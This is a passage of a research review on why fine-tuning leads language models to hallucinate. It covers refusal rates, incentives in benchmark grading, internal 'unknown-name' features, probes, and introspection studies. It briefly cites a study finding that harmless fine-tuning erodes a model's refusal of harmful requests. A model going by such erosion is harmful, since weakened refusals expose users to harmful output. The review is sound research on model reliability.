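Every fine-tuning run included 302 examples of refusal, yet the model almost stopped refusing once half the claims in the other examples were unknown to it. The blind-guess account explains this by the change in the training data. If the other answers contain only known claims, refusal is the only response to unknown material, but once they include unknown claims, confident statements about such material greatly outnumber refusals. The first view has no comparable explanation, because there is no reason why losing old facts would make a model refuse less often.

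This is the best evidence for a learned habit of answering, but it comes from one model and one collection of prompts. The answers also contained fewer claims when all the factual claims were unknown, an average of 12.6 compared with 16.5. A count of refusals can't show whether the model became more willing to write about people it didn't know or worse at recognizing that it didn't know them.

### Learning to guess without new facts

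Reinforcement learning on mathematics separates this view from the first more cleanly, because the model has to store hardly any new facts. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on about 40,000 competition problems. A correct solution scored one point, while a wrong solution or an "I don't know" scored zero, even though every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know.

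After training, all four models refused fewer unanswerable questions. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, for example, went from refusing 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems to refusing 8%. Refusals also fell on unanswerable questions unrelated to mathematics, such as where all the aliens are, to between 1% and 16% across the four models. The models hadn't refused many unanswerable questions to begin with, so the training removed only a weak habit of declining. Still, it did so across subjects and despite an explicit invitation to abstain, which is a broader effect than the studies of unknown facts have shown.

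The researchers then replaced a tenth of the problems with unsolvable versions, such as ones missing a necessary number, and rewarded only "I don't know" on these. After this training, the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B refused 94% of the unanswerable factual questions, compared with 1% after the ordinary training. Llama 3.1 8B refused 70%, compared with 1%. A smaller model specialized in mathematics refused only 35%, and its refusals became common only when about a third of the problems were unsolvable. Most scores on solvable problems fell by five points or less.

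### How far does trained abstention spread?

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. Their results don't establish this, because all their answerable test questions were mathematical. A model that had learned to refuse every factual question would also refuse 94% of the unanswerable ones. This is a real possibility, since refusals of answerable and unanswerable prompts rose together in Becker and colleagues' paired prompts.

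A question that nobody could answer also differs from one that this particular model can't answer. The model has to read a problem carefully to notice that a number is missing, but to decline to give a stranger's birthday, it has to recognize that it has no reliable answer. Success at one task doesn't necessarily carry over to the other.

Abstention seems to carry over from short answers to long ones. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that after training on short questions, Qwen 3 4B refused about 30% of the requests in a difficult long-answer test, where it could otherwise have made unsupported claims.

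Refusal can also spread to prompts that give the model no reason to refuse. In a test of how well models follow instructions, Becker and colleagues' more cautious Qwen refused 30 of 541 prompts, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing. A poem doesn't require facts that the model lacks, so the model had learned something broader than declining when it doesn't know. On the remaining prompts, it did about as well as the model trained on the original examples.

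Training a model to abstain therefore seems to generalize at least as widely as training it to guess, from mathematics to general knowledge and from short answers to long ones. No study has compared the two with equal amounts of training, and a fair comparison would have to count unnecessary refusals as carefully as made-up answers.

Reinforcement learning can make a model either more or less likely to answer. The effect seems to depend more on what the training rewards than on the method. OLMo 3's developers released versions of the model from three successive stages of training. The version trained only on example answers refused 9 of the 500 biographies. Refusals rose to 200 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 229 after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

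### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers know how to make models decline more often, but the models still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to most benchmarks giving no more credit for declining than for a wrong answer. The journal version of their argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment that tests a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answers a question twice, compares its two answers, and declines if they disagree.

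On 4,326 short factual questions, GPT-5 normally got 49% right and, as its scores imply, 44% wrong. With the remedy, it got 42% right and 14% wrong. The safer version is seven points worse on the usual measure, the share of questions answered correctly. All four models lost accuracy with the remedy, which gives developers who compete on accuracy a reason not to adopt it.

The researchers propose an "open rubric", in which the question includes the scoring rule. In one version, a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains. In another, only correct answers count, so the model is told to make its best guess. Under this second rule, the remedy selects the better of the two answers instead of declining. With open rubrics, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty, so developers would no longer be at a disadvantage for adopting it.

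The same experiment shows that a prompt can change the threshold for answering without any training. The models declined more often as the stated reward for declining rose. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the questions unanswered and got 37% right. When told to guess whenever unsure, it got 46% right. This is close to a comparison of free and forced report, and it implies that the model had withheld some correct answers and a larger number of wrong ones.

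Moving the threshold didn't make the models good at deciding when to answer. When a wrong answer lost three or nine times as many points as a right answer gained, all four scored below zero without the remedy, and would have done better by declining every question. Their thresholds may still have been too low, or their confidence in wrong answers too high.

Benchmark grading explains why the industry tolerates a habit of answering better than it explains how a particular fine-tuning run produces one, because six thousand example answers contain no benchmark score. But grading and fine-tuning both encourage a model to answer when they don't reward declining, as the mathematics training did not.

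### The objection from random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues identify Schulman's account as an alternative to their own and argue that their experiment with made-up places is evidence against it. Training on realistic names and training on random identifiers gave the model equal practice at answering without knowledge, but only the realistic names did much damage to its existing knowledge.

The argument counts against the claim that a habit of answering makes a model replace what it knows with guesses, but not against the claim that fine-tuning lowers the threshold for answering. The researchers measured damage on questions that the model had reliably answered correctly before. A model with a lower threshold would still give the same answers to these questions, just as the 90% answer in the earlier example didn't change. The new habit would show up on questions that the model used to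 decline, which accuracy on known facts doesn't measure.

The same reply applies to the model that Kaplan and colleagues trained by changing only its attention layers. The model kept its old facts and learned almost none of the new ones, but it may still have learned to name a country for any place.

This defence limits what the second view can explain. If a lower threshold doesn't affect well-known answers, it can't explain why the model forgot them, so the second view has to attribute that result to interference. A lower threshold can explain why the model invents answers about things it never knew, but Kaplan and colleagues' definition of hallucination excludes those cases.

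Refusals nearly vanished in Becker and colleagues' experiment with known and unknown claims, which comes closest to the missing measurement. But its unknown claims were about real subjects, so it can't show what training on random identifiers would do. The fallback that Kang and colleagues describe depends on which unfamiliar questions the training contained, so a model might learn to answer questions about anything that looks like an identifier but stay cautious about real towns. To find out, researchers would have to start with a model that declines some questions about obscure places, train one copy on realistic names and another on identifiers, and count how often each still declines. If the copy trained on identifiers stopped declining but still recalled its old facts, fine-tuning would have taught it the habit of answering without damaging its knowledge.

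## What language models have to monitor with

If fine-tuning teaches a model to answer too readily, the model must still have some information about what it knows but fail to use it. Fine-tuning can damage a model's check on its knowledge only if that check worked beforehand. It is not obvious that language models have such a check.

Two abilities could count as monitoring in a language model. Within a conversation, the model might be able to distinguish the user's words from its own, which is close to what psychologists call reality monitoring. It might also be able to judge whether its weights store a particular fact. A model could be good at one and bad at the other, because when it answers it has access to the conversation but not to the text it was trained on.

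### Telling its own words from the user's

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a human memory test and gave it to six open models. The test used pairs of related words from the kind of list that leads people to falsely remember a word that wasn't on it, such as "mountain". The model either received both words and had to repeat the second, or received only the first and had to generate a second. It then had to judge whether it had been given the second word or had generated it, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

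In the first experiment, this question came directly after each pair. All six models identified every word they had generated, but they were less reliable about the words they had received. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 got 94% of these right when it did the whole task in one reply and 100% when the steps took several turns. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 got only 48% right over several turns.

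The perfect score did not require memory, because the model could still see the incomplete pair and its own addition. A model that prefers the answer "from me" will also get all its own words right and many of the user's wrong, and the researchers found this preference. Some errors began before the source question, when a model failed to copy the supplied word. The small Gemma model did this 63% of the time in the one-reply version. If it had written a different word, it was arguably right to call that word its own.

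The second experiment added a delay by having the models work through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about where the words had come from. In half of the conversations, they received feedback on every response. Guessing would have been correct 50% of the time.

| | Supplied words correct | Own words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% |
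| Both together | 66.4% | 47.6% |

The models had gone from always recognizing their own words to recognizing them less often than the user's. But most of this reversal was a bias toward answering "supplied". Without feedback, the models called 76% of the supplied words supplied, but also 62% of their own. Most of them had a d′ (the measure of sensitivity introduced earlier) close to zero, so they could hardly tell the two kinds apart. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a d′ of about 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20.

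On average, feedback removed the preference but didn't make the models more accurate. With both kinds of word weighted equally, they were right about 57% of the time with or without feedback. Individual models reacted very differently. After 10 pairs, Llama 3.3 became slightly better at telling the sources apart, with a d′ of 2.3, but its confidence became misleading. A measure of how well confidence separates right judgements from wrong ones, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell to 0.34. This was partly because the model was more confident about one source than the other. For supplied words alone, its confidence became more informative.

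The small Gemma model began to swap its answers, and its d′ fell to about −1. A model with no information about the source would score around zero, so this one must have had some information and reversed it when answering. This is closer to a failure of control than of monitoring.

Across the delayed tests combined, the models were almost exactly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Feedback also nearly quadrupled the odds that they would miscopy a word they had received.

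The delay in this experiment consisted of further turns in the same conversation, whereas a human witness might wait a week or more. Each pair stays available unchanged, along with markers showing who wrote what, as long as it fits into the context window, the limited stretch of text a model can take in. Ranjan and colleagues left the size of this window at their software's default, so for some models the earliest pairs may no longer have fit. Either way, the experiment mainly tests how well a model uses a written record. A model that does this badly might treat its own earlier invention as something the user told it, and so lose a reason to doubt it. But the experiment can't show whether the model could have recognized the invention as false in the first place.

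### Recognizing a name

To decline a question about a stranger's birthday, a model needs some sign that it lacks information about that person. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a sign inside Google's Gemma 2 models, and later in Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the names in between.

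They then examined the model's hidden states with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite each hidden state x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, each a is the strength of that direction, and b is a constant. Most strengths are zero for any given text. Researchers call the directions features, and many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone.

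For every feature, the researchers calculated how often it was active on known names and subtracted how often it was active on unknown ones. To find a feature that worked for all four kinds of name, they picked the one whose smallest difference across the four was largest. They did the same in reverse to find a feature for unknown names. The known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-name feature was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

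A feature can be present without affecting anything, so the next step was to change it. Steering means adding a direction to the hidden state while the model works:

x_new = x + αd

where α sets the size of the push. When the researchers added the unknown-name direction, the smallest model refused nearly every question about unknown names, and it also refused to answer about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction had the opposite effect, though a weaker one. The model had declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but after steering it made up an answer.

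These pushes were about twice as large as the hidden state itself, so they might have effects that never occur in normal use. The researchers got more convincing evidence by editing the model's parameters so that no part of it could write in the unknown-name direction. Refusals fell sharply, so they had apparently depended on this signal. In the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1, steering had similar but smaller effects.

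The features came from the base version of Gemma 2, which had only been pretrained, yet they controlled refusals in the chat version. The model therefore learned to recognize names during pretraining, and fine-tuning seems to have connected this ability to refusing.

### When the name is familiar and the answer isn't

Researchers who traced the steps inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found a circuit that works in much the same way. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model says basketball because his name switches off the default. Nothing switches it off for Michael Batkin, an unknown name, so the model apologizes and says it can't find such a person. When the researchers artificially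 activated the known-answer features, the model named a random sport for Batkin.

The same circuit can explain some hallucinations. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name weakly activated the features for familiar names and known answers, enough to suppress the default. When the researchers turned these features down, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about a less famous researcher.

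This account of the circuit is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work were much stronger than the features' normal activity. Still, the Karpathy case shows how a check based on names can fail, since a model can recognize a person without knowing the particular fact.

A model needs a more specific signal to catch such errors. Ferrando and colleagues searched for one in an earlier Gemma model, at the point just before it begins its answer, using only questions that it had tried to answer. They found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. In ordinary text, this feature responds to statements that a cause is still unknown or that someone's condition was not disclosed. For a randomly chosen pair of right and wrong answers, the feature is more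 active before the wrong one about 73% of the time (an AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance), so it would miss many errors.

### No record of where a fact came from

In people, source monitoring depends on traces of how a memory came about. Park (2026), in *Position*, argues that language models lack such "episodic metadata" about their knowledge, and so can't keep track of its source or context. Park compares what models learn to implicit memory, the kind that lets someone ride a bicycle without recalling any particular lesson. On this argument, hallucination is to be expected.

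The associative memory described earlier supports this objection. It adds every new fact into the same grid of numbers, and nothing in the grid marks which facts came from an encyclopedia and which from a novel, just as you can't work out from a bank balance alone which payments went into it.

But some traces of a fact's history do survive. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of questions and answers, one after another. The questions were about famous people under invented names, so the model couldn't use what it already knew about them. The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's hidden states. A probe could tell people in the first set from people in the sixth with more than 90% accuracy, even for people who weren't in its training data. After some extra fine-tuning, the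 model itself could report when it had learned a name, with about 80% accuracy.

The trace persisted after 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together. A probe could still distinguish the first set from the sixth with about 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The trace reflects how much the model trained on a set as well as how recently. When the researchers trained the model again on an old set, that set moved to the most recent position, and training for longer on one set pushed it in the same direction. Names from the training sets lay at one end of the scale and names the model had never seen at the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the known-name signal in Gemma may be part of the same scale. If so, the model has a rough measure of how recently and how thoroughly it was trained on a name. That measure would be the same for a true story and a false one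 that the model learned at the same time and equally well. The experiment used small, orderly training sets, and the effect may be weaker for facts from pretraining.

These models therefore seem unable to do strict source monitoring of stored facts, but Park's conclusion about hallucination doesn't follow. Most people can't remember where they learned that Paris is the capital of France, and they can be sure of it anyway. Patients who lose their memory for events, like Henry Molaison, don't usually confabulate. The comparison isn't perfect, because these patients acquired their older knowledge with a healthy brain, but it makes it unlikely that a record of past episodes keeps people from making things up.

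Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, go further and argue that language models have no metacognition at all. In their view, a model that writes "I'm not sure" is producing a likely phrase with no internal signal of confidence behind it, and it can't withhold judgement because it must always predict the next word. The last point is weak, since "I don't know" also consists of words that a model can predict. The steering experiments are direct evidence against the rest, because changing a signal inside the model changed its refusals. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are more convincing about what models write about their own certainty, which often has little to do with such signals. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it leaned towards "yes", and steering shifted this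 answer only slightly.

### The dispute over introspection

A model could use a signal about its own knowledge without being able to report it. Several experiments appear to show that models can also report on their internal states, but Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the experiments show this. They set two conditions. The first, which they call privileged access, is that the report depends on something in the model that an observer couldn't work out from the prompt alone. The second is that the model represents something about its own states, such as that an answer was a guess, and doesn't simply have those states.

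They first re-examined an experiment in which models read sentences about good and bad behaviour, each followed by a label derived from the model's own hidden states, and then had to label new sentences. Llama 3.1 did this fairly well, but simple classifiers that saw only the words did at least as well on one set of labels. When the researchers constructed another set that had no connection with the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

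In another experiment, models had to predict how strongly they held on to a stored fact when the prompt contradicted it, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. Llama 3 chose the right one of three strength classes 46% of the time. A classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome", or their equivalents for other facts, was right 50% of the time, perhaps because well-known names tend to go with firmly stored facts. The model's apparent insight into its own beliefs could then be a judgement about how common the names are.

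Singh and colleagues also repeated a test by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in which a researcher adds a concept to a model's hidden states and asks whether the model detects an injected "thought". In Lindsey's test, Claude models sometimes detected the injection. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they left the hidden states unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 could often distinguish an injection from a normal trial, but they frequently mistook the manipulated prompts for injections. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell manipulated prompts from injections, so the models may only have noticed that something was odd.

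These results show that success in the original tests is weak evidence of introspection. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show that models lack introspection, and suggest that models could probably learn to separate the two kinds of manipulation.

The objection applies less to the signal for known names, because that signal's effect on refusals doesn't depend on the model's own reports and so can't be an artefact of how a model talks about itself. The signal may well rest on cues in the prompt, such as an odd spelling or a rare surname, but a check on knowledge doesn't have to involve strict introspection. In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, monitoring only has to produce an estimate of whether an answer is right, and people also make such estimates partly from familiarity. A language model that declines to answer because a name looks rare is using a crude method that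 often works.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models act strategically on their own confidence, using a method from animal research that avoids self-reports. Leading models released since early 2024 increasingly did, on both factual and reasoning questions. The ability was coarse, appeared only in some settings, and seemed to differ in kind from that of humans.

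### How good the checks are

Researchers can measure a model's monitoring without settling whether it introspects. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, review the methods. One takes two measures from research on people. The first, d′, here describes how well the model does the task itself. The second, meta-d′, describes how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Dividing one by the other gives

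M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An M-ratio of 1 means that the model's confidence reflects all the information behind its answers, and a lower value means that some of it is lost. Researchers can therefore use the ratio to compare a knowledgeable model with an ignorant one, although the method works best for questions with a fixed set of answers.

Studies of this kind mostly find that models' monitoring is weak to moderate. Models can predict better than chance whether they will succeed at a task, but their predictions don't improve as they become more familiar with the task. Long reasoning sometimes improves their answers while making their confidence less informative about whether those answers are correct.

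Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, explain why a model with well-calibrated confidence may still be unable to tell which answers to withhold. Suppose a model is 60% confident in every answer and gets 60% of them right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning that it matches the success rate, but it is the same for right and wrong answers. To decide which answers to withhold, the model needs confidence that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two, and in published tests on realistic factual questions it is usually between 0.70 and 0.85.

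On the usual bell-curve assumption, this range corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7 to 1.5. Koriat and Goldsmith's students had a d′ of 1.8 or 1.9 on ordinary questions and 0.9 on misleading ones. The questions and methods differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model's ordinary performance is close to people's performance on misleading questions.

A model that is poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones can avoid errors only by also withholding many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that answers a quarter of its questions wrongly. To reduce its error rate to 5% by declining doubtful questions, it would have to give up 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 it would still lose about 28%, and the loss drops below 5% only at about 0.95. A developer who raises the threshold for answering in a model with weak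 monitoring will therefore lose many correct answers, however the model's habit of answering arose.

Yona and colleagues propose that models hedge instead of declining to answer, with hedges that match their internal confidence. They argue that this is easier than recognizing the truth because it depends only on information inside the model. If the model would give a different answer when asked again, it should sound unsure. A wrong answer that the model gives every time would still sound certain, but the hedges would at least warn the user about answers that vary.

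Some evidence suggests that training can help. Liu and colleagues report that models expressed their uncertainty more faithfully after reinforcement learning that also rewarded them for judging their own performance accurately. But Yona and colleagues warn that a model may learn to hedge without tracking its own confidence, for example by sounding unsure whenever a question contains a rare name. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the model's internal confidence while keeping the question the same, and see whether the hedges change too.

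### What carries over from people

The distinction between memory, monitoring and control works well for measuring what a model does, but less well for describing its parts. In Gemma, steering towards the unknown-name feature also reduced the model's attention to the name when it looked up facts, even if the name was famous. The signal that helps the model decide whether to answer therefore also affects what it can recall. Damage to this signal could look like a failure of memory, and might explain the weakened attention that Dang and colleagues found after fine-tuning.

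The theory of how people judge a memory's source applies less well to language models. Ranjan and colleagues see their results as consistent with the theory, which predicts an advantage for outside information when the judgement depends on memory. But most of their models could barely tell the sources apart, and a preference for one answer explains most of that advantage. The theory also predicts more errors about imagined words that come to mind easily, as closely related words do. In the models, how closely the words were related made almost no difference to source judgements. The models were slightly better at copying the words they received when those words were closely related, an effect with no counterpart in the human theory.

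Language models come closest to human monitoring with the quick sense of never having come across something, which most confabulating patients keep. Models such as Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku have a working equivalent. It depends heavily on familiarity, so it may easily give the wrong result. Fine-tuning a model on text about a few thousand people it doesn't know could make it treat their names, and perhaps similar names, as familiar, even if it has learned nothing true about the people.

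## Third view: fine-tuning breaks or silences the check on what is known

A model that has lost a fact but can still detect that the fact is missing can decline to answer, as people with severe amnesia often do. For the model to confidently invent an answer, something else must also fail. On the third view, fine-tuning causes this second failure, either by damaging the model's check on what it knows or by stopping that check from influencing the answer.

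This argument is strongest for a model that declined to answer before fine-tuning. Suppose a chat model refuses to give a stranger's birthday before fine-tuning and makes one up afterwards. It never knew the birthday, so fine-tuning can't have erased it and must instead have changed whatever made the model decline. The argument is weaker for base models, which nobody has trained to decline. A base model may invent answers after fine-tuning because all its training questions came with answers.

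### A destroyed signal or an ignored one

Suppose a feature inside a model has a strength of 0.9 for unfamiliar names and 0.1 for familiar ones, and the model declines to answer whenever the strength is above 0.5. After fine-tuning, the model answers questions about everybody.

After fine-tuning, the feature may have a strength of 0.1 for every name. The model would then have lost the information that separated strangers from celebrities, which is a failure of monitoring in the strict sense. Or the feature may still have a strength of 0.9 for strangers but no longer affect whether the model answers, which would be a failure of control with monitoring intact.

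The view that fine-tuning makes a model ignore its signal of what it knows is close to the second view, on which fine-tuning teaches a habit of answering. With only a lower threshold for answering, however, the decision still depends on the signal, so the model declines the most doubtful questions first. If the signal has no influence at all, as in the model that Kang and colleagues trained on randomly placed "I don't know" answers, d′ drops to about zero, as it would if the signal were gone. To tell a destroyed signal from an ignored one, researchers therefore have to examine the model's internals or test how easily further training brings the refusals back.

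### Unfamiliar biographies and weakened attention

The best candidate for a damaged check comes from Dang and colleagues, who found that models pay less attention to a person's name after learning new facts. The researchers invented 3,000 people, with names such as Darreus Hsiao, and gave each a birth year, death year, field of study and university. They trained a small Qwen 2.5 model on biographies of 2,000 of them. Half of the 2,000 then supplied known facts for fine-tuning, and the other half supplied the test questions. The remaining 1,000 people, whom the model had never encountered, supplied the unknown facts.

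One version of the model practised on known facts about all four attributes. In four other versions, the researchers replaced every question about one attribute, such as birth years, with questions about unknown people. The published results give these averages:

| Test questions | Fine-tuned on known facts only | One attribute entirely unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Known people, the replaced attribute | 54.0% | 24.9% |
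| Known people, the other three attributes | 54.0% | 52.5% |
| Real facts from outside the experiment | 19.9% | 16.4% |

The damage extended to real facts unrelated to the invented people, but most of it was limited to the attribute that had become unfamiliar. The other attributes may have been damaged less than the real facts because the model was still being trained on them.

Dang and colleagues then varied the share of unknown facts within one attribute. Accuracy fell slowly as long as some known examples of that attribute stayed in the training set. When they removed the known examples, accuracy fell steeply, even with only a few unknown ones left. They conclude that a wholly unfamiliar type of knowledge does more harm than the overall share of new facts would suggest. Part of this drop could occur because a model fine-tuned on no known birth years gets no practice recalling one in response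 to a question. Comparing it with a model fine-tuned on no birth-year questions would show how much of the loss the unknown facts cause.

The researchers also built tasks that require brief reasoning, such as working out whether a person's birth year is odd. When one of these tasks used only unknown people, accuracy on the same task with known people fell from 70% to 39% on average. To see why the damage spreads to other tasks, they rewrote the questions. One version asked whether the year is even, which reverses the meaning with almost no change in wording. Another kept the meaning but changed most of the words, asking whether the year "can be classified under the category of odd values".

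| Rewritten question | Reported drop in performance |
|---|---|
| Similar words, same meaning | 18.8% |
| Similar words, different meaning | 16.6% |
| Different words, same meaning | 6.7% |
| Different words, different meaning | 5.9% |

The damage spread mainly through shared wording. This is hard to reconcile with a general disposition to confabulate, which shouldn't depend so much on a question's wording.

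Dang and colleagues attribute the pattern to attention. A model's attention to the words of a question adds up to a fixed total, so if less goes to the name, more goes to the words around it. During fine-tuning on unknown people, attending to the name helps little because the model has stored nothing about them. The model may learn to rely on the phrasing instead, and then do the same for other questions with similar phrasing.

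If this is right, fine-tuning could damage memory and monitoring together, because a model has to read the name both to retrieve a fact about the person and to notice that the person is unfamiliar. But the experiment doesn't show that monitoring failed. All the test questions were about people the model had learned about, and the score measured only whether the answer was correct. A wrong answer could come from failed retrieval, failed monitoring or both.

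The evidence that attention causes the errors is also mixed. When the researchers penalized changes in the output of the attention layers during fine-tuning, the model made fewer errors on the unfamiliar attribute and on real facts. But on the real facts, attention to the name fell further than it had without the penalty, so the penalty apparently did not reduce errors by keeping attention on the name.

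Their remedy of adding known facts at the end of training is easier to interpret. Known facts helped even when they made up only 5% of the training data, and they worked much better at the end than when mixed in throughout. The added facts even helped with attributes they didn't cover. A few examples about universities can't have retaught the model anyone's birth year, so many of the missing facts must still have been stored rather than erased by fine-tuning. This doesn't show what happened to the model's check on what it knows.

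### Honesty that returns in sixty steps

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* that the signal survives fine-tuning. (This is a different team from the one that trained models on competition mathematics.) They divide honesty into self-knowledge (recognizing what one doesn't know) and self-expression (saying so). In their view, fine-tuning damages only self-expression.

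Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model, on HotpotQA, a collection of factual questions, and it became worse at declining questions that have no answer. They then trained it further on examples that included the answer "I don't know", and its honesty score rose sharply within 60 training steps. They take this as a sign that the model still had the ability, since learning it from scratch would presumably take longer.

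They also trained probes on the model's hidden states to separate answerable questions from questions with a false premise, such as "How many eyes does the sun have?" The probes worked well at every layer of the fine-tuned model. Probes trained on the model before fine-tuning also worked afterwards without adjustment, so the information was still stored in much the same form.

Something similar happens with refusals. According to *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), harmless fine-tuning can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, while a probe from the original model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The distinction remains intact in the hidden states at the request itself but weakens along with the refusals at the last token before the reply, so a researcher who looked only at that token would conclude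 that fine-tuning had eroded it. The paper also cautions that a probe can show that hidden states contain information without showing that the model uses it.

The 60-step recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can raise its honesty score by refusing nearly everything. The score, F1, combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are justified. The false-premise test has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so a model that refuses every question scores 66.7 out of 100. Retraining on "I don't know" raised the model's score on this test from 56.5 to 68.6.

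Shi and colleagues also report the difference between the two refusal rates, from which the rates themselves can be worked out approximately:

| Model | False-premise questions refused | Answerable questions refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on HotpotQA | 50% | 26% | 0.6 |
| Retrained on "I don't know" examples | 86% | 65% | 0.7 |
| Selected neurons reset | 89% | 71% | 0.7 |

The retrained model refused far more questions, both false-premise and answerable, but was hardly better at telling the two apart. For a model fine-tuned on medical exam questions, the same calculation gives a d′ of 0.8 in all three conditions. The recovery on this test is therefore mostly a higher threshold for answering. The table also shows that fine-tuning hadn't completely silenced the signal, because the fine-tuned model still refused false-premise questions about twice as often as answerable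 ones.

The last row of the table shows the effect of a repair that Shi and colleagues designed. They looked for neurons, the model's small computing units, that mattered for honest answers but not much for the new task, and that fine-tuning had changed substantially. They restored these neurons to their earlier values and adjusted them to fit the rest of the model. The repair used only 256 examples and took about four minutes, and the model kept nearly all its accuracy on HotpotQA.

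On other tests the repair did more than raise the threshold. The gap between the two refusal rates grew from 14 to 36 percentage points for questions about concepts that don't exist, and from 31 to 43 points on average over five tests. Applying the same adjustment to randomly chosen neurons raised the average gap to 36 points, so the choice of neurons accounts for only part of the gain. More importantly, resetting neurons can't show whether fine-tuning destroyed a signal or left it intact but ignored, because the reset restores whatever those neurons used to do, which could include producing the signal as well as acting on it.

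### What the wording of a question gives away

The probes that still work after fine-tuning are the stronger half of the case, but a probe can succeed without detecting what the model knows. If a model usually fails on questions about obscure films and succeeds on questions about capital cities, a probe can predict its errors from the topic alone.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well such cues predict wrong answers. They gave questions to a separate text-reading model with about 23 million parameters, far too few to hold much factual knowledge, and used its output to predict which ones Llama 3 8B would get wrong. Without any information from inside Llama, the predictions had an AUROC of between 0.67 and 0.83 on six collections of questions. In the collection where topic mattered most, a probe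 on Llama's hidden states reached 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the small model. When the test questions covered different topics from the training questions, the probe dropped to 0.70 and the small model to 0.58. The probe had therefore used some information in Llama's hidden states that the small model couldn't get from the question, but much less than its original score suggested.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, makes this comparison the standard for a probe. He used Google's Gemini to generate 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data ended. Without the obscure questions, a probe could succeed just by detecting the year, because the easy questions would all be old and the impossible ones all new.

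For each model, he trained a probe on the hidden state just before the answer begins, and four simpler classifiers that saw only properties of the question. These included its words, its length, any year it mentioned, its subject and how hard he expected it to be. The probe counts as evidence about the model's internal state only if it does better than the best of the four. The main comparison was between questions that a model refused and questions that it answered wrongly:

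| Model | Always guessing the commoner outcome | Best classifier without hidden states | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.6% | 67.6% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.9% | 93.6% | 95.8% |

The probe clearly beats the control for Qwen and Gemma, but for Llama the margin is no larger than the normal variation between parts of the data. A later check flagged 22 of the 400 questions about recent events for wrong answers or false premises. The smallest model graded all the replies, and when another model graded them more strictly, Qwen's margin over a classifier that saw only the question's words shrank from 7.7 to 3.9 points.

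Qwen's refusals nearly always start with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the direction this probe found corresponds to the word "as". So the probe detected the model's decision to refuse, which belongs to control, but not necessarily any knowledge behind it.

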